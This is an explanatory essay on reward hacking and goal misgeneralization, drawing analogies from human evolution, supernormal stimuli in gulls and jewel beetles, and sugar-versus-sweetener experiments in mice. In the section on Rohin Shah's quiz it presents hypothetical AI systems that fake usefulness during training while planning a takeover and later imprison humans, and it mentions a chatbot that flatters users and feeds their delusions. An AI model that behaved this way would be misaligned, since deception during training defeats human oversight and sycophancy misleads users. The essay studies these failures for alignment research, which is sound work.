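# Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization in evolutionary analogies for AI training

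## Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and the two levels of human evolution

Evolutionary analogies for AI training compare natural selection, which changes genomes over generations according to how well they spread, with machine learning, which changes a program's numerical settings step by step according to how well the program scores on a task. Either process may produce something that pursues goals other than what it was selected or trained for, and writers on AI risk cite human beings as proof that this happens.

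Two examples come up often. People like ice cream, which no distant ancestor ever tasted, and many eat more of it than is good for them. People also use condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used both kinds of example in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that a taste for sugar and fat, harmless in ancestral surroundings, led to Oreos and Doritos once people had the technology, and he made the same point about reproduction using birth control. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), summarising the book that Soares wrote with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as tastes that would have been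 very hard to predict.

Yet eating ice cream and using condoms seem to be different kinds of failure. Someone eating ice cream gets exactly what the taste system rewards, so the fault appears to lie in the reward. Someone using a condom usually knows that sex can lead to pregnancy and has decided not to have a child now, so the departure from reproduction appears to lie in what the person wants. The first resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, and the second resembles what they call goal misgeneralization.

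Condoms and rich food do not divide neatly between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) pointed out that the brain does not check for reproductive efficacy before granting sexual pleasure, which makes the condom look like an exploited reward as well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses rich food as one of its human examples of goal misgeneralization. Seeing how these accounts can both be right requires following the steps between genes and wishes one at a time.

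### From genes to goals

Genes become more common when they help their carriers leave offspring or help relatives who carry copies of the same genes. Biologists call the measure of this success inclusive genetic fitness. Selection changes which genes are present in the next generation, but it cannot correct a living person's desires.

Genes can build a brain that learns, including circuits that produce reward, a signal that strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, places these circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures at the base of the brain. They mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. In his *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he claims that every human desire, including compassion and justice, comes directly or indirectly from these circuits. Asterisk's essay *The Sweet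 Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his picture as a "steering" system that evolution largely built, interacting with a "learning" system that picks things up from experience over a lifetime. Someone who doubts that compassion reduces to innate reward can still accept the weaker claim that reward plays a large part in what people come to want.

*"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the chain with an imaginary designer called Ev, who works in Africa 100,000 years ago. She wants each human to be about as fit as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives her humans a powerful learning algorithm and then has to decide what it should learn from. She connects damage detectors in the body to an unpleasant signal so that they avoid injury, and a sweetness detector on the tongue to a pleasant signal, adjusted by hunger, so that they eat sugary food. She watches a few groups,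 tunes the settings and leaves. The humans then learn for themselves which trees bear fruit and whom to trust, and they develop desires that Ev never specified.

Personifying evolution as Ev is convenient but slightly dangerous. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay hostile to the whole comparison, objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It grants that the argument survives if one treats evolution as a "loss function", the score that training drives down. Fitness is then a standard by which some variants persist and others vanish, without anyone needing to want that result. In biology, a trait's "purpose" is shorthand for what it did that caused it to spread.

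*F* is fitness, or how much a behaviour helps the person's genes spread, including through its effects on relatives. *R* is brain reward, the score that the reward circuitry gives the behaviour when it happens. *G* is the learned goal, or what the person is trying to bring about. Each ranks behaviours from better to worse, and the rankings can disagree in two places, between *F* and *R* and between *R* and *G*.

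One gap lies between *F* and *R*. The circuitry may reward something that does nothing to spread genes, or fail to reward something that would help. Some gap is unavoidable if learning is to happen at all, because *R* arrives within moments, whereas *F* depends on a count of descendants that the learner may not live to see. Langosco and colleagues point out more generally that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real target, often gives more frequent feedback and is simpler to learn. They cite work by Singh and others showing that a learner with limited experience can do better by the true standard when it trains on a proxy.

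The other gap lies between *R* and *G*. In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. The drug would score very well on *R*, but the person acts on plans that rest on a learned sense of what is worth having, and those plans rule it out. Some people even alter the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone.

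The common complaint that people do not want what evolution "trained" them to want compares *F* with *G* and leaves out *R*. A difference between *F* and *G* could come from the gap between *F* and *R* or the gap between *R* and *G*. The two gaps can also cancel, as in the drug case, where a person who turns away from *R* ends up closer to *F*.

### The two failures defined

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward signal in a way that defeats its purpose. In the stock example, a program playing a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in training, across a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy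 to another can raise one score while lowering the other.

The paper's cleaning robot shows how easily a proxy can conflict with the true reward. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot earns a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, the conflict disappears. But the paper proves that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant and so expresses no preference. The theorem applies only loosely to evolution, because fitness is not a reward function in a well-defined decision problem. It would still be surprising if *R* and *F* never conflicted, but we can infer little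 about how badly things will go from the existence of a conflict alone.

A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), requires an actual loss of true reward relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did. If ancestral eating is the base policy, a diet that tastes better than the ancestral one would count as reward hacking only if it left the eater less fit. An occasional ice cream that didn't reduce fitness would not count.

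Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with correct rewards competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the far end and ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for any learning system. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. A robot that walks into a wall and stays there has failed to generalize, but it has not shown a wrong goal. The definition depends only on what task the behaviour would count as performing well, so the system doesn't need to have anything like a desire.

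A toy case from the same paper shows how correct feedback can leave room for a wrong goal. Alice wants an assistant to book her flights and shows it two past choices. Both times she took a direct night flight over alternatives with one stop, some of them cheaper and some by day. Her real preferences put weights of −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on flying at night. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain the two choices equally well, because her dislike of stops was strong enough to settle both. An assistant that learns the second set gets both examples right, but when offered a list of direct flights, it picks an expensive one at night. Alice's feedback was accurate but didn't include enough examples to rule out the wrong weights. The two sets lead to different choices only under distribution shift, when the situations the system meets differ from those in training.

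Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from that imperfect goal.

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs Inner Misalignment* (2022) offers a quick way to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, which is to ask how the original reward function would score the competent but undesirable behaviour. A high score points to a fault in the reward, which alignment researchers call outer misalignment. A low score points to a fault in what the system learned to pursue, or inner misalignment. The boat gets a high score and the coin-ignoring agent gets a low one. Ngo adds that the test becomes less reliable as the new setting grows stranger, since there may be several reasonable ways to extend the old reward function to it. Applying the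 test to humans raises a different problem, because it is unclear which score to use.

### Two readings of one history

In the selection-as-training reading, natural selection is the training process, fitness is its signal, and a person, including their innate tastes, is the trained product. Soares uses this reading, as do Langosco and colleagues when they describe humans as a product of evolution who care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

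On the lifetime-as-training reading, training begins at birth or somewhat before, the signal is brain reward, and the trained product is the adult's way of thinking and acting. Byrnes's *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021) compares a human being with an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running the agent, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent. Evolution has no role in this comparison because engineers write the code instead. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes allows it a small role, as something like an automated search over a handful of adjustable settings.

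| Part of AI training | Selection as training | Lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| Training signal | Fitness, *F* | Brain reward, *R* |
| What training changes | The genome | The brain's connections |
| Trained product | A person, with innate drives | An adult's habits and goals |
| Engineers' code | No close counterpart | The genome |

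Byrnes argued for the lifetime reading in 2021 on the grounds that humans had designed and understood every learning algorithm in common use. He expected the same of future general AI, with engineers writing the learning algorithm and choosing the reward function, as the genome does for a child. He was arguing against a scenario in which an automated search finds the AI's inner workings, does most of the real design work, and can then stop while the AI thinks on its own. Soares challenges the point about design work. He told Clearer Thinking that engineers understand the procedure that shapes a modern language model but not what comes out of it; the models are "grown rather than crafted". Both observations are true of current systems. People write the training code and choose the rewards, which favours the lifetime reading, but nobody lays out the finished network by hand, which is why selection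 looked like a good comparison in the first place.

The choice between them changes what a failure is called, even when every fact about the behaviour stays the same.

| Behaviour | Selection as training (signal *F*) | Lifetime as training (signal *R*) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating ice cream until it harms health | Goal misgeneralization: a taste that once led to nourishing food now leads elsewhere | Reward hacking: the brain scores the ice cream highly and the body suffers |
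| Refusing an addictive drug | No failure: the refusal usually helps fitness | Goal misgeneralization, as Byrnes uses the term: *R* favours the drug and the person declines |

Both labels for food appear in the literature. Byrnes lists ice cream with video games, social media and fentanyl as things that hit innate drives "harder and more directly" than what came before, and calls the pattern reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues give "eat rich food" as one of the proxies surrounding a difficult goal such as maximising fitness. The two accounts are compatible. Sex with a condom can likewise be described both ways, since the pleasure registers in *R* and the lack of a child only in *F*.

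The two readings are not fully symmetrical, because reward hacking requires both a signal and a purpose that the signal can fail to serve. In the lifetime reading, *R* is the signal and *F* can stand in for the purpose, provided we don't take Ev too literally. The selection reading already uses *F* as the signal, and it has no further purpose for that signal to serve. A man who fathered hundreds of children through a sperm bank would be succeeding by natural selection's only standard, not cheating it. Under the selection reading, then, human departures from fitness all tend to look like goal misgeneralization, whatever their mechanism. This accounts for much of the apparent agreement between the ice cream story and the condom story.

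Whether the drug example counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Byrnes concedes that avoiding addiction seems good, but replies that it seems good from the agent's point of view, while a programmer who had written the reward function would see a system overriding it. Ngo restricts both kinds of misalignment to undesirable behaviour, so that a system can disobey a bad reward and still count as aligned. If *F* sets the standard of what is desirable, a person who refuses heroin is not misaligned under Ngo's definition. Byrnes's usage is better for asking whether a reward function controls a learner, and Ngo's is better for asking whether anything has gone wrong.

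### Rohin Shah's quiz

These difficulties are not limited to biology, where nobody wrote the specification. In January 2023, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, reported much the same confusion over an invented AI system. He had asked a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each of two scenarios was a case of outer or inner misalignment.

In the first scenario, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one and reward the system when they merge it. They judge usefulness correctly throughout training. Once in use, the system builds farms where captive humans spend their days merging worthless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the system noticed it was being trained and wrote useful code to look helpful while it planned its takeover.

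A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario describes the same case with more information, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the first can be inner or ambiguous but not clearly outer.

Shah examined the definitions that might preserve the distinction. One compares three objectives that Shah and colleagues had already separated: the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they build into training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. A mismatch between ideal and design is an outer failure, and a mismatch between design and revealed is an inner one. In the quiz, however, the design objective could be "useful code, as a programmer would judge it" or "code that a programmer merges". The failure is inner under the first wording, because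 the farms score badly on it, and outer under the second, because they score very well. Training never included a farm, so what happened in training cannot establish which wording was the real one.

A different definition considers only the feedback the system received and classifies the failure as inner if that feedback was good. This avoids guessing at rewards nobody gave. It also points to a remedy, since bad feedback calls for a better feedback process and bad generalization calls for more varied training. But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback rewards good outputs, both scenarios are inner. If it must reward good outputs produced for good reasons, then the humans in the second scenario gave bad feedback every time they merged a deceptive pull request, and that scenario becomes outer. Classifying failures by root cause instead helps with mixed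 cases, but many failures have no single root cause.

Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort every failure into one of the two categories. He kept the clear cases, classing the racing boat as a faulty specification and the CoinRun agent as goal misgeneralization. For the rest, he preferred to ask about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what information the model has that its overseers lack. The quiz was small and informal, and Shah was much less sure that researchers would stay confused if they had time to think. Those he asked changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. But more thought does not remove the dependence on definitions. Soares faced this problem when his interviewer suggested that a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions might just be earning the approval it was trained to earn. Soares called the line "a bit" blurry, because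 training data may not settle whether the target was to help people or to flatter them.

### Four questions for any case

The label "reward hacking" or "goal misgeneralization" is worth using once the facts of the case are known. Answering four questions establishes most of those facts, for both people and machines.

**What counts as the training signal?** For a person, it could be *F* or *R*. For a chatbot, it could be the judgements of human raters or the output of a reward model, a second program trained to predict those judgements. If an argument uses *F* for one example and *R* for the next, the two examples address different questions.

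Ngo's test, applied only to rewards the learner actually received, is whether the signal scored the behaviour highly when it occurred. Ice cream tastes sweet as it is eaten, so the reward *R* is high. Fitness, *F*, is harder to judge, because a single dessert or a single night's contraception may not change how many descendants a person leaves.

CoinRun clearly shows the same learner behaving differently in a new setting, because one network is trained with the coin at the end of the level and then tested with the coin somewhere else. A hunter-gatherer who first encountered ice cream at thirty would resemble that network, but a child who grows up eating it does not, because ice cream was part of the child's training. On the selection reading, the learner is a changing population of genomes, and selection continues in the new surroundings, so there is no clean boundary between training and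 use.

**Does the learner know the outer objective?** The outer objective is the standard by which an optimising process keeps or changes what it produces. For natural selection, that standard is fitness. Yudkowsky observed that no one had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Ancestral people therefore could not have adopted it as a goal, however well their behaviour served it, and we can infer little from this about what they would have chosen if they had known of it. A biologist who understands fitness and decides not to have children is in a different position, as is an AI system that can describe in detail what its developers want but does something else.

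## Supernormal stimuli in birds and beetles

Gull chicks and beetles have no concept of fitness and don't make plans about offspring, so their mistakes are simpler to study than human ones. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The most famous examples come from the biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls in the 1940s.

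### The red patch and the striped rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes an early test by a biologist named Goethe, who showed newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

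Tinbergen then used cardboard heads with patches of various colours, and his results were less clear than the textbooks suggest. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later attributed this to having presented the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of his models. Red did not come first when they showed it more often, as he had, but it did when they showed every model equally often, a design that Tinbergen had described in print but never carried out. Chicks had lost interest in the red model because they saw it so much. Tinbergen was right about red, although his own experiment had not shown it. An essay by ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's accounts of the study departed further from the data over the years (abstract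 reproduced in Machteld, 2013).

The supernormal result came from a larger series that Tinbergen and Perdeck published in 1950. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts that a model with a long, narrow bill drew unusually strong pecking. The most effective model was a long, slender red rod with a pointed end and three white bands near the point, which hardly resembled a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, so Ross-Smith tried the rod on chicks of a closely related species. She also added the rod's features to a model head one at a time.

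| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The rod drew twice as many pecks as the head, and most of the gain came from the stripes, which no gull has. The size of the effect is less certain. In a companion experiment, Ross-Smith used models that each lacked one of the rod's features. There the ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, which was not a statistically significant difference. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, found that a long, thin bill did no better than a standard one in another species.

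It is also unclear whether the rod works as an exaggerated beak. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees its parent's bill from below, an angle that makes the red patch look long and thin. Ross-Smith built a model head as seen from below, but chicks pecked it about as often as the ordinary one. She leans towards the explanation that the rod looks like food, since chicks eat worms and small fish, many of them thin, reddish and ringed. Conover and Miller had earlier found that chicks peeped at model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods, as though they took the rods for food rather than a parent. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

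### Eggs and beer bottles

Many ground-nesting birds will sit on almost anything rounded. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, made about two hundred fake eggs, including giant and square ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Eieren van Baerends*, size and shape mattered a great deal to the gulls, while colour and spot pattern made little difference. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours. The textbook example is an oystercatcher struggling to sit on a dummy egg far larger than its own.

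Supernormal stimuli can also arise by accident. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded 375 ml beer bottles in Dongara, Western Australia. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* describes the species as glossy and golden brown, about four centimetres long, with males that fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. The brown glass bottles were also glossy, and much larger than the beetles.

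Gwynne and Rentz then put four bottles side by side on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). None left until the researchers removed it. One male elsewhere stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Beer did not attract the males, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the spout, according to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), a broadcast of the same story. The researchers set out no females for comparison, so the test showed that a bottle is enough to trigger mating and hold a male there, but not that males prefer bottles to females.

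### Why exaggeration works

Tinbergen argued that an unlearned response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. He also held that the effects of separate cues add up. Male grayling butterflies seldom chased a white paper model that glided, but painting it dark or making it flutter improved the response equally. Ross-Smith's figures fit this rule closely. The gains from adding each of the four features singly to the head sum to about 11 pecks, and the whole rod gained 10.5. If the response depends on the sum of a few cues, an object can draw a very strong response without looking much like a gull.

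A stronger cue can draw a stronger response even beyond the natural range, because selection acts only on responses to cues that occur in nature. Suppose that a gull's eggs are always between 6 and 8 centimetres long, and that an egg's pull on the bird equals its length minus 5. Real eggs then have a pull of between 1 and 3. If the same rule holds for longer eggs, a 12-centimetre dummy has a pull of 7, more than double that of any real egg. Under a second rule, the pull is the same up to 8 centimetres but drops by 1 for every centimetre after that. The dummy would then have a pull of −1, and the bird would leave it alone. Selection on real eggs could not favour either rule, because both produce the same behaviour towards every egg that a gull has ever laid. The flight-booking assistant presents the same problem, since two sets of weights can fit all the evidence and still produce different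 behaviour in a case that has never come up.

Selection may still explain why the response increases with size. Pebbles smaller than eggs are common, and a gull that sat on them would waste its time, so a bias towards larger objects could help. Giant egg-shaped objects were too rare for selection to act against that bias. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that even natural variation in the size of the parent's spot strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged.

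Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals that learn their responses. Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch of light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, then tested them with other wavelengths. The resulting curve is a generalization gradient, a graph of how strongly an animal responds to stimuli that differ from the one it learned. When only one stimulus has been rewarded, the response is usually strongest at that stimulus and weakens on either side.

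The peak moves when the animal also learns that a similar stimulus brings no reward. For example, a rat might get food for choosing a rectangle of length 10 and nothing for choosing one of length 8. In a simple model, the rat generalizes each lesson to similar lengths, and its response to a length is its learned tendency to choose it minus its learned tendency to avoid it.

| Length of rectangle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
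|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction learned at 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Avoidance learned at 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Net response | −2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The rat responds most to a rectangle of length 11, even though that length was never rewarded. Moving from 10 to 11 reduces attraction a little but reduces avoidance more. Psychologists call this peak shift. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the evidence and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, although peak shift usually refers to learned responses and supernormal stimulation to innate ones.

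The subtraction only approximates what animals do. Models of this kind generally predict a bigger shift when the two training stimuli are closer together, but in *Generalization of color by chickens* the shift was smaller after chicks had learned a fine distinction between colours than after a coarse one. The response does eventually fall, as the table shows. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes the preference as directional but limited. Ross-Smith found the same pattern when she varied the thickness of her rods. Pecking rose from 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds for a 1-millimetre rod to 18.6 at 3 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12. This decline is compatible with the claim that a proxy fails under exaggeration, which requires only that the response peak outside the range where the proxy was reliable.

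### Whether the animals are hacking a reward

AI safety writers often describe supernormal stimuli in terms of satisfaction. *Superstimuli*, an entry by brook, Multicore and Ruby on the AI alignment research website the Alignment Forum, defines them as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral environment while harming survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. This definition may fit the entry's example of a candy bar, but it fits the gulls poorly, because a chick that pecks at a rod gets no food and no one has shown that it gets any satisfaction.

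Reward hacking requires a reward signal that drives learning, and these responses appear with very little learning. Goethe also tested two chicks that had hatched in an incubator, and Tinbergen reported that they too pecked more at the red patch than at the painted-over one. Before it had seen another stickleback, a male that Tinbergen raised in isolation responded to the red belly of a dummy male and the swollen abdomen of a dummy female as other males did. The closest machine counterpart is an image classifier that has finished training. It may label a meaningless pattern, unlike anything in its training data, as a bird with high confidence, but it receives no reward for doing so.

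Mating may well be rewarding to a male beetle. If males that had mounted one bottle looked for more because the first had felt good, it would be fair to call this reward hacking. But Gwynne and Rentz recorded only that males landed on bottles and stayed, which a reflex would explain equally well as long as the trigger was still present.

Experience can make an animal harder to fool. Tinbergen reported that a male cichlid raised alone would court something as crude as a silvery ball. Males raised among their own kind courted only live females and ignored every dummy, however accurate. Learning can also create a preference for exaggeration, as peak shift shows, but the rat gets no extra reward from it. The experimenter rewarded the correct rectangle every time, and the rat generalized wrongly from that training. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than to reward hacking, if a preference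 for long rectangles counts as a goal.

The beetles also came across their bottles by accident, rather than by trying out objects and keeping whichever had the strongest effect. Tinbergen and Perdeck did search that way, varying their models and noting which ones drew the most pecks. Natural selection has done something similar with cuckoos, whose chicks have large, colourful mouths and intense begging calls that stimulate host parents more than the hosts' own chicks do. In both cases, something other than the exploited animal did the searching. A learning system that adjusts itself to raise its own score does the searching itself, as happens when a chatbot is optimised too hard for a learned measure of approval. An animal that finds exploits only by chance is limited to those already in its surroundings, so the rarity of beer bottles in a beetle's past does not indicate how soon a searching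 system would find an equivalent.

On the selection-as-training reading, the signal is fitness, and the beetle's behaviour scores badly because time spent on bottles produces no offspring. The mating response evolved before the population encountered bottles. This points to goal misgeneralization, and the case probably meets the behavioural definition from Shah and colleagues, because the males fly, search and mount as competently as ever. On the lifetime-as-training reading, neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralization has much support, because nobody has shown that brain reward trained the response. On either reading, the beetles show that a proxy can work for a species' entire history and then fail when a new manufactured object appears, with no earlier failure as a warning.

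Calling the beetle's response a goal adds little, however, and the egg studies suggest caution about doing so for birds. A coot that aimed to raise only its own young would treat a foreign egg the same way wherever it lay. Science Trends' *The Push-Me-Pull-Me Allure Of Bird Eggs* describes an experiment in which coots rolled back every foreign egg that researchers put just outside the nest, although coots reject about 40 per cent of single foreign eggs laid inside it. Tinbergen also saw uncoordinated responses when he gave a herring gull a normally shaped wooden egg painted red. Gulls throw red objects out of the nest, but they also sit on egg-shaped ones. The bird repeatedly started to sit, then stopped to peck at the egg. If it managed to settle, the colour no longer had any effect.

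## Ice cream and sucralose as exploits of the brain's reward for sweetness

People eating ice cream and gull chicks pecking at a striped rod are both making a mistake, but only the people have been shown to get a reward as they make it. Sweet substances activate receptor cells on the tongue and palate, which send hardwired signals to brain circuits that make the eater seek more. For most of human history, the sweet foods people could get were mainly fruit and honey, which supplied energy that people often lacked. Those who liked sweetness ate more of these foods and, on average, left more descendants. Sweetness worked as a proxy because sweet foods usually contained energy and extra energy usually helped people survive and reproduce.

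Ice cream weakens the link between energy and fitness. It intensifies the cue, with more sugar than most fresh fruit and far more fat than sugary wild foods usually contain, though it still delivers the energy that sweetness has always indicated. But someone who already has plenty to eat gains nothing from the extra energy and may be harmed by it, and such a surplus is now normal. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) note in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* that the average American consumed less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and consumes over 100 today.

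Sucralose, the sweetener sold as Splenda, is intensely sweet but has almost no calories, which weakens the link between sweetness and energy. It seems to exploit the brain's reward for sweetness more purely than ice cream does, and it would be disastrous for a starving person. For someone who eats too much, it may be less harmful than ice cream because it gives the pleasure without the surplus energy. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, switching from sugary cola to diet cola may not count as reward hacking, since it may leave the drinker no less fit.

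A sensor that measured energy after swallowing would detect that sucralose provides almost none, but it wouldn't correct the reward for ice cream, which provides plenty. Mice have a sensor of roughly this kind.

### What the gut adds to the tongue

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, separated sweetness from energy by using mice that lacked the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes the procedure. At first, the sweet-blind mice showed no preference for sugar water over plain water, whereas ordinary mice strongly preferred the sugar water. Both groups then had alternating access to water and sucrose (table sugar) for six days. Afterwards, the sweet-blind mice also drank significantly more sucrose than water. When the experiment was repeated with sucralose,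 ordinary mice still drank more of it than water, but the sweet-blind mice did not.

The team also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. Sucrose and sucralose both raised it in ordinary mice, but only sucrose raised it in sweet-blind ones. Energy could therefore drive the reward system without taste. But the ordinary mice released no more dopamine for sucrose than for sucralose, so on this measure the calorie-free sweetener worked as well as sugar. All the animals had gone without food and water beforehand, and well-fed mice might respond differently.

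Ordinary mice do learn to prefer sugar when given longer to choose. Tan and colleagues offered nine of them a bottle of glucose and a bottle of acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Their preference shifted within a day, and by 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

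The team traced the switch to a nerve pathway from the gut. Glucose pumped into the gut activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, but the sweetener did not. The response to glucose disappeared when the researchers cut the vagus nerves, which carry signals from the gut to the brain. They also used a toxin to silence the sugar-activated neurons in six mice. These mice still chose either sweet drink over water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review of the field, concludes that the innate attraction to sweetness and the learned preference for sugar use different circuitry.

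This gut signal is part of *R*, the brain's reward, and not a correction that the animal reasons out for itself. Byrnes locates most of the reward circuitry in the brainstem, where the signal arrives, and the hypothalamus, which contains cells that the signal needs. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, sweet-blind mice learned to favour the side of the cage where they had received sucrose, choosing it 70 to 79 per cent of the time. Mice without one type of hypothalamic neuron chose it at chance, 50 per cent of the time.

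The gut sensor is also a proxy. Tan and colleagues found that it responds to molecules that one intestinal glucose transporter can carry, whether or not the body can burn them. They tested MDG, a modified glucose that mice absorb but cannot use for energy, and fructose, which contains energy but is not carried by this transporter.

| Substance | Usable energy | Activates the gut pathway | Creates a preference |
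|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |

In fruit, fructose usually comes with glucose, so a sensor that misses fructose would seldom have done an animal much harm. MDG shows that a synthetic molecule can fool the gut's sensor, just as sucralose fools the tongue's. The researchers also bypassed the gut sensor altogether by engineering the brainstem neurons so that a drug would activate them. They then put the drug in the less sweet of two flavoured drinks. Preference for that flavour rose from 18 to 61 per cent. In mice without the engineered neurons, it rose only from 19 to 21 per cent.

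Other experiments suggest that the body also responds to energy itself. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose in the stomach to those paired with MDG. Infusing glucose into the vein from the gut to the liver raised dopamine, but infusing MDG did not. Mice might therefore prefer MDG to a sweetener but still prefer real sugar to MDG, which would make the system harder to fool than Tan's experiments imply.

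Researchers also dispute the role of the vagus nerve. According to *Learning of food preferences*, animals in several studies still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the nerve's branches below the diaphragm were cut. But Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the preference for sugar to a type of gut cell that signals to the vagus. The route matters less here than the behaviour, which several laboratories have reproduced. Mice with access to both sugar and a calorie-free sweetener learn to prefer the sugar.

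The sweetener's advantage thus lasts about a day. Ice cream's lasts longer because the glucose in its sugar and its fat both drive preference through the gut, which reinforces the signal from the tongue. Tan and colleagues suspect that the missing gut signal explains why artificial sweeteners have had so little effect on people's sugar consumption over four decades. They suggest developing sweeteners that activate both the tongue and the gut pathway. These would be designed to trigger the gut's sugar sensor without supplying sugar's calories, for the eater's benefit.

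### How far people are fooled

The evidence that people have the same pathway is weaker. Charles Zuker, whose laboratory did the work with Tan, believes that humans have essentially the same one, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children*, a 2026 review, cautions that the rodent findings do not show what determines children's choices. Studies of whole diets are more directly relevant to how people eat, but they cannot isolate a single circuit.

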